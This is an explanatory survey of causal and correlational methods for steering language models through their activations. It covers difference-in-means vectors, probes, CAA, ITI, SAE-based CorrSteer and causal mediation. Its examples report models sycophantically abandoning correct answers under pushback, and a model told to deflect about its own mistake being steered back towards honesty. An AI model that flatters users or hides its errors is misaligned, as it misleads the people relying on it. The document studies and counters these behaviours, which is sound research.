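# Causal and correlational methods for steering language models

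## What steering is, and what makes a method causal or correlational

Steering a language model means changing what it writes by deliberately altering the model rather than rewording the request. Developers can do this through the training data, or by training the model to match a stated attribute, such as a sentiment or a topic. Much recent research instead involves altering the model's activations while it runs. Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way from a prompt to the next word. A researcher finds a vector that represents a concept, such as politeness or refusal, and adds it to the activations at a chosen point. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector.

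The technique takes little compute and often works, but it also often fails. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes early optimism that faded as later findings showed that a steering vector's effect can vary considerably with the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer. Researchers disagree about how to fix this. Part of the disagreement is over how to choose the vector and where to add it, and whether correlations are enough to guide those choices or causal evidence is needed.

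### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each one, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position keeps one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and altering the relevant parts of a model, write one layer as two additions (leaving out some normalisation steps):

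x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Only the attention block, which consists of many parallel attention heads, moves information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens, and adds the result to the stream at that position. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

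Since the stream is a running sum, a researcher can slip in one more term:

h → h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and position, v is the steering vector and α is its strength. The later layers process the altered activation as usual. The same addition also works on the output of a single attention head before it joins the residual stream. Too large an α can degrade the output. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave valid responses more than 88% of the time for α up to 2, but less than 68% of the time at 4, where its output began to break down.

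### Sycophancy, and the tools for studying it

Buchan's target, sycophancy, is a model's tendency to match the user's opinion at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to us. The model correctly answers that it lived closer to us. The user politely expresses doubt, and the model apologises and reverses its answer. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, gave up about 41% of its initially correct answers in this way. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) reports rates of 42% and 43% for two even smaller models on different questions.

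To find a vector for sycophancy, a researcher needs examples with more of it and examples with less. A contrast pair is two inputs meant to differ only in the concept. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) uses two requests to critique a haiku, identical except that the user loves the poem in one and hates it in the other. A sycophantic model praises the poem in response to the first request and criticizes it in response to the second.

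The simplest way to get a vector from such examples is the difference in means. Call the set of inputs with the concept D⁺ and the set without it D⁻. Then

v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) over x in D⁺ − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x) over x in D⁻

which is the average activation on one set minus the average on the other. Adding v moves an activation in the direction that leads from the second average to the first.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the concept from the activation, using p(y=1|h) = σ(w·h + b). Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts w and b to fit labelled examples. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the concept is decodable at that place, and the weights w give a direction that can also serve as a steering vector. Success on the training examples isn't enough, because activations have so many dimensions that almost any labelling of a few dozen points looks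 separable. In a pilot with 52 conversations, Aamir and Bin Adil found that a difference-in-means direction scored 0.81 on the conversations used to compute it but 0.53 on held-out questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In ablation and activation patching, researchers change an activation and measure the effect on the output, such as a change in the probability of a critical reply. Ablation sets a component, a direction or a feature to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces a component's activation with its value on another input. For example, a researcher might paste the output of one attention head on the "hate" haiku into a run on the "love" haiku. A component that passes on the effect of the changed input is called a mediator.

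Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem. Models seem to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so the concepts overlap. An SAE is a separate network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, which typically holds 16 to 128 times as many directions as the activation has dimensions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity in the dictionary. Each learned direction is an SAE feature, and researchers can steer with one feature or a weighted sum of several.

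### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to the internals of language models, using refusal as its example. The levels apply equally well to sycophancy. Let y be 1 if the model gives up a correct answer under pushback and 0 if it keeps it. Let h be the activation at some layer just before the model's second answer.

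The associational question is whether p(y|h) differs from p(y), that is, whether knowing the activation helps predict the reversal. A probe can test this. If the activation does help, capitulation is decodable at that layer, but this doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

The interventional question is about p(y|do(h := h′)). Pearl's do-notation means that someone has set h to h′, in place of whatever the earlier layers would have produced, and left the rest of the computation alone. If the rate of capitulation changes, the researcher can conclude that changing this activation changes capitulation under the conditions of the test. This does not show that the activation is *the* mechanism of sycophancy, since other components might have the same effect.

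The counterfactual question is about a single case. The model gave way in the dinosaur conversation, but would it have kept its answer if the activation had been h′? Pearl's method is to infer the background conditions from what happened, change one thing, and work out the result with the background held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the middle step, and they list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. The gap seems small for the narrowest version of the question, because a transformer that always picks the most likely next token gives the same output every time for the same input, so a researcher can rerun the conversation with h replaced. But the rerun doesn't show which h′ would amount to "less deference, everything else the same", which is usually what people want to know.

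### Why association does not settle intervention

Park and Lee work through a small clinical example. A physician gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of the patients and treatment 1 to everybody else. Under treatment 0 the youngest 40% of people would recover. Treatment 1 is a little worse, and under it the youngest 30% would. (Park and Lee leave the size of this gap open; ten points is one value it can take.)

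If the clinic gave everyone treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if it gave everyone treatment 1. But treatment 1 looks far better in the clinic's records, where 30 out of every 80 patients on it recovered, or 37.5%, while nobody on treatment 0 did, because all of them were old. Age is a confounder because it influences both who gets which treatment and who recovers, and here it reverses the ranking.

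Correlations between activations and behavior can be confounded too. Suppose a model abandons its answers under pushback more often when questions are obscure, and its activations also encode obscurity. The average activation for abandoned answers will then differ from the average for retained answers partly because the abandoned ones involve more obscure questions. A probe could predict quite well from the obscurity signal whether the model will abandon an answer, even though adding that signal to an activation might have no effect on whether it does.

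Aamir and Bin Adil dealt with a problem of this kind. Some questions are more prone to reversals than others, so the topic of the question confounds a plain comparison between reversals and retained answers. They took each question that had produced at least one reversal and at least one retained answer, computed the difference between the two averages within that question, and then averaged these differences over all such questions. This removes whatever depends on the question alone, but a direction found this way may still carry some of the wording of the pushback, which is the one thing that varies between conversations about the same question.

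### What "correlational" describes

Adding a vector v to an activation h is always an intervention, even if v is random. It produces the output distribution p(y|do(h := h + αv)), a quantity on the second level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. "Correlational" and "causal" describe how the researcher chose the direction v, the site at which to add it, and the data used to derive both. Many methods are correlational in one of these choices and causal in another.

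Difference in means and probes both find a direction from activations, without checking how changing those activations affects the output. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) credits earlier work on difference in means with showing that it captures a causally relevant direction. That may well be true of many such vectors, but researchers have to test them to find out. When the researcher writes both prompts of a pair, as with the haikus, the difference does measure the causal effect of the changed word on the activation, but not the effect of the activation on the reply. A causal method of choosing the direction takes that second effect into account, for example by adjusting v until the model produces the desired reply.

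*Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that steering may push activations to values that no input would produce. An analysis built on such interventions may show how to control a network's reasoning without showing how the network reasons.

The choice of where to steer is independent of the choice of how to steer. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues treat the two separately, combining several rankings of attention heads with several ways of altering the heads. One ranking, which they call correlational, uses the accuracy of a probe on each head. For another, they patch each head in turn and measure how much more likely the contrasting reply becomes. *COMPASS* (2026), a method for improving a model's reasoning, combines correlational and causal steps. It takes its direction from the difference between a model's correct and incorrect attempts, then uses interventions to find the few heads that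 carry this direction to the output.

Choosing a steering site from correlational evidence can work well or badly. Genadi and colleagues trained a probe on the residual stream that detected sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy, yet steering there worked less well than steering a small set of attention heads, which they had also ranked by probe accuracy. Probe accuracy thus helped them find useful heads, but it did not predict the weaker result in the residual stream.

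Trial and error can also add a causal step to a method usually called correlational. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a recipe in which the researcher computes a difference in means for every layer and token position, then picks one of the candidates. If the researcher picks by adding each candidate and looking at the output, the choice of site is based on measured effects. Genadi and colleagues gave this trial and error as a reason to prefer probes, whose accuracy suggests a site before anyone has intervened.

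The data get less attention than the other two choices but can matter as much. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares three difference-in-means vectors for sycophancy, computed in much the same way from different data. The first uses two versions of a model, from before and after a round of preference training. The second uses only the earlier version. The third also uses the earlier version, but with a short phrase of agreement or disagreement added to the replies. The third vector steered capitulation most effectively and left the text most coherent.

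A steering vector also depends on how the examples used to compute it are labelled. Buchan subtracted the average activation before agreeing answers from the average before disagreeing ones. The resulting vector reduced sycophantic agreement but also made the model less willing to affirm that the Earth is round. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) computes separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattery, and reports that each can be steered with little effect on the others. The models and tests differ, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Still, if the agreeing examples mix deferential and honest agreement, subtracting the averages can't separate the two.

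Researchers take four positions on how to make these choices. Some think differences between average activations are a good enough guide, since a researcher can test the resulting vector and discard it if it fails. Others concentrate on where to steer, and would first measure which components carry a behaviour to the output. A third group trains the intervention, whether a vector or a small added module, on the output it should produce, without searching for the concept's own direction. A fourth group, which includes Joshi and colleagues, wants researchers to establish first which internal variables the available evidence can identify, because otherwise a vector that works in one setting may fail in the next for reasons nobody can foresee.

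## The case for steering along observed differences in activations

The argument for steering along observed differences in activations is that it requires little understanding of how the model works. A researcher who wants a more honest model can average its activations on honest text and on dishonest text, then subtract the dishonest average from the honest one to get a steering vector. This doesn't require a theory of honesty or a map of the components that produce it. Whether the method is good enough depends on how often such vectors work and on whether a researcher can tell in advance which ones will fail.

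### Four ways to find a direction

Activation addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, requires no training or dataset, only a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researcher subtracts the residual stream on "Hate" from the residual stream on "Love" at one layer, then adds a multiple of the difference to the activations at the start of a new prompt. This should make the model's continuation warmer. But "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than the feeling they express, for example in the phrases they usually appear in, and with only one pair the researcher can't average out those other differences.

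Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024, averages over many pairs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates it with a question about short-sightedness: would the model prefer (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now? The researcher makes two inputs from this question, identical except that one ends with the answer B and the other with the answer A. The model reads both, and the researcher records the residual stream at the answer letter. Over n questions the vector is

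v = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

where xᵢ is the question, yᵢ⁺ the answer that shows the behaviour and yᵢ⁻ the answer that doesn't. To steer, the researcher adds αv at the same layer at every step of generation. The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, so pairing doesn't change the arithmetic. It does guarantee that both averages cover exactly the same questions.

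Representation engineering, a broader programme that Zou and colleagues set out in 2023, often starts from the same differences but summarises them with a principal component, the direction along which a set of points varies most. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i. The researcher flips the sign of every other dᵢ, so that the average is close to zero, and takes the first principal component of the result. This direction is the top eigenvector of

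mmᵀ + S

where m is the mean of the original differences and S is their scatter around that mean. If m is long compared with the scatter, the component lies close to m and the method nearly reproduces CAA. If the pairs disagree with one another, the component can follow the longest axis of the scatter instead, which may have nothing to do with the concept. A principal component also has no sign, so the researcher has to go back to the labels to find out which end means "more honest".

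Inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues also published in 2023, looks for places as well as directions. The researcher collects questions with true and false answers, records the output of every attention head at the last token, and trains a separate probe on each head. The heads whose probes do best on held-out examples make the shortlist. During generation the researcher then shifts the output of each chosen head:

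head output → head output + ασθ

Here θ is a unit direction for that head, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, so α gives the size of the shift in standard deviations. The heads are chosen using the probes, a method that advocates of causal head selection dispute, but θ needn't come from the probes. Li and colleagues got better results by shifting along the difference in means than along the probe's weights, even though the probe is the better classifier.

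### What the methods cost and what they achieve

Braun measured how many pairs a CAA vector needs, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets about a model's personality and attitudes. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from random subsets using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most datasets gave a similarity above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which inflates the similarities a little, but the estimate of how many pairs are needed probably has the right order of magnitude. Running the model twice on each of a couple of hundred questions takes very little compute.

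Some behaviours can be steered using fewer examples. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) uses 50 scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B plays an assistant that has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two versions of the system prompt, one ending with an instruction to report truthfully and the other with an instruction to deflect. The researchers recorded the model's activations on its own replies under both versions, fitted a probe to these activations, and steered along the probe's weights.

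On new scenarios, another language model graded the replies for honesty from 0 to 100. The model scored 93 when instructed to be truthful and 24 when instructed to deflect. Steering raised the deflecting model's score to between 62 and 77, depending on the exact form of the intervention, but lowered coherence from 94 to between 87 and 89. The steered scores are for the best layer and strength from a sweep over all 80 layers, so they are somewhat optimistic. They also required steering at every token, including those of the prompt. Steering only the tokens of the reply gave honesty scores no higher than 42.

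The range of settings in which the honesty direction worked seems more impressive. Steering along it raised scores on a standard honesty benchmark, suppressed deception in the social game Among Us, and restored honesty in a model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. None of these settings involved a system prompt telling the model to deflect about a past mistake. The results would be hard to explain if the direction had captured only some quirk of the 50 scenarios.

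Why should an average of differences work at all? Part of the answer is that a good set of contrast pairs is a small controlled experiment. Suppose the activation for question x and answer y is a sum of three parts:

h(x, y) = g(x) + s(y)u + r(x, y)

The first part, g(x), depends only on the question. In the second, s(y) is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and u is the direction that belongs to the behaviour. The third part, r(x, y), is the remainder. Subtracting the activation for y⁻ from the one for y⁺ removes g(x), and with it the effects of the question's topic, length, difficulty and wording, which the researcher doesn't have to list or even know about. Averaging over pairs then leaves u plus the mean of r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻). If the remainders vary haphazardly, this mean shrinks as the number of pairs grows. If they change systematically with the answer, for example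 because the answer showing the behaviour usually has the same letter, that difference stays in the vector however many pairs there are.

Replies that a model happened to give don't control for confounders as well as constructed pairs do. This may be why the best of the three sycophancy vectors in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* came from replies with an added phrase of agreement or disagreement. Steering with that vector varied the rate at which the model changed its answer after a challenge from 90% to 0%, while a random direction lowered it only to 43%. Comparing the three vectors isn't a clean test of constructed against natural pairs, because one of the other two vectors also used two versions of the model.

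### The direction that reads a concept and the direction that moves it

CAA steers along a difference in means, and Herbster and colleagues steered along the weights of a probe. Both directions come from the same data, but the probe's weights are a *filter*, which extracts a signal from measurements, while the difference in means is a *pattern*, which describes how the measurements change when the signal changes. Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction in 2014 for brain imaging, where researchers were interpreting the weights of their classifiers as maps of brain activity.

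*Shaping & Monitoring* restates the argument for the activations of a neural network. In simplified form, let

h = cu + ε

where c is the strength of the concept, u is the direction in which the activation moves when c changes, and ε is everything else that moves it. Assume that all three average to zero and, crucially, that c varies independently of ε. The pattern is the best linear prediction of the activation from the concept. Since ε is unrelated to c, the covariance of h and c is Var(c)u, and so

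pattern = Cov(h, c) / Var(c) = u

The filter is the best linear prediction of the concept from the activation. Ordinary least squares gives

filter = Σ⁻¹ Cov(h, c) ∝ Σ⁻¹u

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the filter away from directions in which the activation varies a lot for other reasons. This is what a good detector should do, but the resulting direction is no longer the one in which the concept moves the activation. The two agree if the activation varies equally in all directions, and in general not otherwise.

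The difference in means is a pattern, because if c is +1 for half the examples and −1 for the other half, Cov(h, c) is exactly half the difference between the two class averages. This makes it less surprising that Li and colleagues found that the better classifier can be the worse steering vector.

A case with two numbers makes this concrete. Let c be deference, again +1 or −1, and let n be a chatty tone that varies independently of deference, with variance 1. Suppose the activation consists of

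x₁ = c + n

x₂ = n

The deferential examples average (1, 0) and the others (−1, 0), so the difference in means points along (1, 0). The probe's weights are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ equals c exactly. On its own, x₂ contains no information about deference, but the probe uses it to cancel the tone in x₁. The probe detects deference perfectly but makes a poor steering vector, because adding (1, −1) to the activation also makes the reply less chatty.

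So far the difference in means is the clear winner. But now suppose that the deferential examples in the contrast data also tend to be chattier, so that n = 0.5c + e, where e is independent of c and has variance 1. The activation becomes

x₁ = 1.5c + e

x₂ = 0.5c + e

and the difference in means becomes (3, 1). It has picked up the confounder. The probe's weights are still (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ is still c. It's tempting to conclude that a researcher who suspects confounding should steer with the probe. Working out what each vector does to the two quantities shows why this doesn't follow:

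| Vector added | Change in deference (x₁ − x₂) | Change in tone (x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| α(1, 0) | +α | none |
| α(1, −1), the probe | +2α | −α |
| α(3, 1), the confounded difference in means | +2α | +α |

For the same change in deference, the probe and the confounded difference in means shift the tone by equal amounts in opposite directions. Converting the probe into a pattern doesn't help, because multiplying (1, −1) by the covariance matrix of the confounded data gives a multiple of (3, 1) again. To find (1, 0), the researcher needs data in which deference and tone vary separately, or some outside knowledge of how they relate. Careful contrast pairs can provide such data, so the case for the difference in means depends on the quality of the pairs.

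*Shaping & Monitoring* also compares the two kinds of direction, though in an image classifier. The researchers trained the classifier to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs in which every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land. During training, they penalised it for relying on a direction that represents the background, then measured its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

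To choose the direction, they looked for the unit vector v that maximises

R²(v) · V(v)^γ

where R²(v) measures how well an image's position along v predicts the background, and V(v) is the variance of the activations along v. Setting γ to 0 gives the filter. Setting it to 1 gives the difference in means, and as γ grows very large the direction turns into the first principal component of the activations. At the filter end, worst-group accuracy was about 61% with a linear classifier and 63% with a nonlinear one. It rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then fell. The difference in means sits on this plateau, if not always at its highest point (the nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 points better near γ = 1.5).

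The experiment used a vision model and applied the direction as a training penalty, not as a steering vector, so it is indirect evidence about steering language models. The photographs used to find the direction showed each bird on both backgrounds, so the independence assumption held by construction. The experiment therefore shows what happens with good contrast data but doesn't test what happens when the data is confounded.

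In language models, the choice between the two directions sometimes hardly matters. Herbster and colleagues compared their probe directions with the CAA vector at every layer. For compassion, where the two classes barely overlapped, the average cosine similarity was 0.99 on Llama and 0.98 on Qwen3.6-27B. For honesty, it was 0.94 on Llama and 0.80 on Qwen, where the classes overlapped more.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found a much larger gap. They recorded activations while a model reasoned step by step, and pasted each one into a run where the model had to answer the same question directly. They then trained probes to distinguish the activations that led to the right answer from those that didn't. Across 150 probes, the median cosine similarity between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 on Llama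 3.1 8B and 0.23 on Qwen 2.5 7B, while the pattern and the difference in means agreed almost perfectly, at 0.99. The weights were also less stable across different sets of training questions.

Separation is one explanation for the contrast, since these probes were good but far from perfect. Sample size may be another. Herbster and colleagues had 50 scenarios and a probe with a penalty on large weights. With so few examples in thousands of dimensions, such a probe can't learn much about Σ and may stay near the difference in means. Mehrafarin and Konstas had more than a million activations per layer across their 25 tasks. If sample size is the main reason, close agreement between the two directions is less reassuring than it looks.

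### Predicting which vectors will work

CAA vectors fail often enough that some warning would be useful. Braun measured the effect of steering on each test question by the change in

logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where a logit is the score that the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Averaged over the 36 datasets, steering moved the model toward the intended behaviour. But on about a third of the individual questions it moved the model the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. At 50%, the direction of the effect on any one question is a coin flip.

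Better training prompts don't seem to make steering more reliable. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. But no kind of prompt clearly worked better than the others, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind tended to be hard to steer with all of them.

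Braun found two statistics, both available before any steering, that predict how well a vector will do. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual pair differences and the steering vector. The second is how well the two classes separate along the vector. After projecting every activation onto the line through the two class averages, Braun computed

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

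which is the gap between the averages measured in standard deviations. Across the 36 datasets, higher values of either statistic went with larger effects and with fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

Even good steering vectors fit their own training data loosely. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average, which is the steering vector. In the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, because differences that point in conflicting directions cancel out in the average. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine similarity with the vector would be about 0.5 (an angle of roughly 60 degrees) for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 (more than 75 degrees) for the least steerable.

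*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends the search to six models and 38 datasets covering personality, truthfulness and safety. Its best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

The ratio's numerator is the squared length of the difference in means, and its denominator is the variance within each class, summed over all dimensions. Steerability is measured as the slope of the logit difference with respect to steering strength. The ratio's correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 for individual models and 0.76 with all models pooled, and it stayed at 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. The rank correlation, however, fell to 0.56 after controlling for the dataset. So the ratio distinguishes easily steered behaviours from hard ones better than it ranks layers for a single behaviour.

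*Signatures* investigates why the SNR is predictive by using synthetic activations in which the concept's true direction is known. The SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched the true direction. It correlated only weakly with the number of other active features (−0.33) and not at all with how much the features overlapped. This suggests that vectors with a high SNR work because they are close to the concept's true direction.

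This explanation doesn't account for confounding, because the other features in the synthetic data vary independently of the class. In the example with deference and tone, the SNR is 4/4 = 1 for the clean data and 10/4 = 2.5 for the confounded data. The confounder raises the ratio by increasing the separation between the two classes, even though it makes the vector worse. A high ratio therefore suggests that the vector will have a consistent effect, but it's much weaker evidence that the vector will do only what the researcher wanted.

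Part of the correlation with effect size could also be mechanical, because Braun didn't rescale the vectors to a common length before steering. Pairs that agree with one another produce a longer average, and adding a longer vector has a larger effect at the same nominal strength. The same concern applies to the SNR, which has the vector's squared length in its numerator. Vector length can't so easily explain the correlation with the share of questions that moved the wrong way, which depends on the sign of each effect and not on its size, so the result on reliability seems the more convincing of the two.

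Both works warn that their findings are correlational. Braun suggests that agreement, separation and successful steering may all have the same cause, which is that the model represents only some behaviours along a single coherent direction. *Signatures* likewise acknowledges that an unknown third variable could explain both the recovery of the right direction and the success of steering.

Braun's comparison of prompts comes close to testing whether closer agreement between pair differences itself improves steering. Adding instructions or worked examples made the differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors didn't steer any better. When the prompts had no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough to produce a vector with a similarity above 0.95 to the full-data vector on most datasets. Braun tested all the vectors on plain questions in the original format, which may have put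 the newer prompts at a disadvantage. Still, directional agreement helps to identify behaviours that a fixed vector can handle, but raising it doesn't by itself seem to make a behaviour more steerable.

Some targets may have no single direction that works across inputs. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question by taking the average of the activations that had led to the right answer and subtracting half the average of those that hadn't. They rotated the model's last activation to point along this direction before the model answered directly. Accuracy over 25 reasoning tasks rose from 46% to 85% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 86% on Qwen 2.5 7B, above the 69% and 77% the models reached by reasoning step by step. Averaging the directions over all the questions in a task removed the gain, leaving accuracy at 46% and 50%.

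The result shows that a fixed vector can fail even though directions that work exist for most individual cases. However, the method in its current form can't be used to answer new questions, because sorting the activations requires knowing the right answer. The sorting is also interventional, since the researchers pasted in each activation to see what it did. The subtraction contributes only a small part of the gain on Llama, where the average of the successful activations gave 80% without it.

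### Choosing by correlation, then checking by intervention

A researcher can also let correlations propose candidates and let steering decide among them. *CorrSteer* (2025) describes a method of this kind for SAE features. The model first generates answers to a set of prompts whose correct outcomes are known, and the researcher records the highest activation that each feature reaches while the model writes. For each feature zᵢ the method then computes the correlation with success, y:

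rᵢ = Cov(zᵢ, y) / √(Var(zᵢ) · Var(y))

In one version of the method, the candidate from each layer is the feature with the highest positive correlation. Its strength cᵢ is its average activation on the prompts where the model succeeded, so it doesn't need to be tuned by hand. During generation, the researcher adds cᵢ times the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream. The decoder is the half of an SAE that turns features back into activations. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, the encoder, which reads features, acts as a filter and the decoder acts as a pattern, so the decoder is the appropriate half to steer with. Another version also tests the candidates on validation data and drops those that don't help.

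On Gemma-2 2B, steering one feature per layer raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 52.21% to 55.48%. Fine-tuning reached 55.75%, but it changed 2,724 answers, 41% of which became wrong, while steering changed 879, 21% of which became wrong. Accuracy with steering still reached 55.12% when the researchers left out features related to answer format, so the method did more than teach the model to reply with a letter.

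*CorrSteer* also reports two controls, one with randomly chosen features and one with shuffled success labels. Both brought accuracy down to about 6%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers. The controls therefore show that steering with arbitrary features at these strengths breaks the model. *CorrSteer* presents them as proof that the correlations matter, but they don't show how much better the chosen features are than other features that leave the model working, which would be a more informative comparison.

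The results on safety show the usual trade-off. At the default strength, the model refused 60.36% of harmful requests, up from 46.4%, but it also refused 21.89% of harmless ones, up from 2.37%. At twice the default strength, refusals of harmful requests collapsed to 7.5% as the output became incoherent. (*CorrSteer* advertises an improvement of 27.1% on the same harmful requests, about twice the 14 points in this sweep.)

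A test of social bias best shows what each step adds. Without steering, Gemma scored 59.46% on the test's ambiguous questions. Steering with one feature from each of 25 layers, chosen by correlation alone, raised the score to 62.06%. Checking these features by intervention left 7 of the 25, and steering with those 7 raised it to 66%. Correlation found the useful features but also selected 18 that the model did better without. Removing those 18 raised the score more than the original selection had.

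## The case for choosing where to steer by measured causal effect

*CorrSteer* selects features by correlation and then uses interventions only to filter them. Researchers who favour causal localisation would intervene first, to measure which components pass the behaviour on to the output, and steer only those. If the rest of the model never uses the information in a component, adding a vector there has no effect or, at a high enough strength, damages the text. Following the philosopher James Woodward, *Causal Abstraction* states the general principle that explanation and control go together, so someone who knows which components store the variables behind a behaviour should be able to control it.

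### Measuring what a component passes on

The usual tool is causal mediation analysis, which epidemiologists and statisticians developed to measure how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig and colleagues first applied it to language models in 2020 to study gender bias. They changed a word such as "nurse" in a prompt and measured how much of the resulting shift in the probabilities of "she" and "he" passed through particular neurons and attention heads.

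Suppose a researcher wants to know which heads make a model write in verse. Let x be a question with a request to answer in prose, and x* the same question with a request for verse. Let r be the model's prose answer and r* its verse answer. The outcome is how strongly the model favours the verse answer:

m(x) = log p(r*|x) − log p(r|x)

This can be computed from an existing answer, without generating new text. Running the model over the answer gives a probability for each token, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-probability of the whole answer.

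Changing the request from prose to verse has the total effect

TE = m(x*) − m(x)

Now let z be the output of one head. The head's indirect effect is the change in m when the request stays the same and only this head's output switches to the value it has on the verse request:

IE = m(x; do(z := z(x*))) − m(x)

For the direct effect, the researcher changes the request and holds the head at its old value:

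DE = m(x*; do(z := z(x))) − m(x)

"Direct" here means by any route that avoids this head.

The indirect effects of individual heads need not sum to the total effect. Suppose two heads carry the request for verse, either one is enough, and the total effect is 6. Switching either head alone gives an indirect effect of 6, so the two sum to 12. But disabling either head while the model reads the verse request changes nothing, because the other head still carries the request. If the model needs both heads, switching either one alone gives 0, and disabling either one removes the full effect of 6. The ranking of heads can therefore depend on whether the researcher switches them or disables them.

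This way of measuring indirect effects is called activation patching. It requires a separate run for every head and every pair of requests. A model with 40 layers of 40 heads each needs 80,000 patched runs for 50 pairs, or 160,000 if each run covers only one of the two answers.

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a first-order approximation. If m changes roughly in proportion to z between the two values, then

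IE ≈ ∇m · (z(x*) − z(x))

where ∇m is the gradient of m with respect to z, taken on the prose request. One backward pass gives this gradient for every head at once, so each pair needs two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass costs about as much as two forward ones, which makes the total for 50 pairs roughly 200 passes, about 400 times fewer than with activation patching. The approximation fails where m bends. If small changes to a head do nothing and a large one flips the answer, the gradient is close to zero and attribution patching misses the head.

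### Finding the heads that switch a model from prose to verse

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues turned these measurements into a steering method, Generative Causal Mediation. A workshop version from July 2025, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, explains that the more direct approach of steering each head in turn to see which works best requires a person or another model to judge the resulting text. This takes a lot of work and gives only coarse feedback, whereas log-probabilities are easy to compute and reflect small changes.

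To steer a model towards verse, the researchers collect 50 pairs of requests, with a long prose answer and a long verse answer for each pair. They estimate every head's effect on the probability of these answers and rank the heads. They then add a steering vector to the outputs of only the top few per cent while the model generates text. Scoring whole answers suits a behaviour like verse because line breaks and rhythm run through the entire text, and the first word rarely shows whether an answer is a poem.

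The experiment covered three models (Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, OLMo-13B and SOLAR-10.7B) and three tasks with 50 pairs each: inducing refusal, reducing sycophancy, and switching from prose to verse. The researchers compared five rankings of heads. Three were based on causal methods, namely activation patching, attribution patching and knockouts, which disable a head and measure the change. The fourth used probe accuracy, as in ITI, and the fifth was random.

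The experiments combined each ranking with three steering methods. Difference in means uses the difference between two average activations, mean steering uses a single average activation, and ReFT (representation fine-tuning) trains a small intervention on examples. With 10 strengths and 12 shares of heads, this gave 16,200 settings. A steered answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the concept, fluency and relevance. The judge agreed with a human on 82% to 95% of answers, depending on the task.

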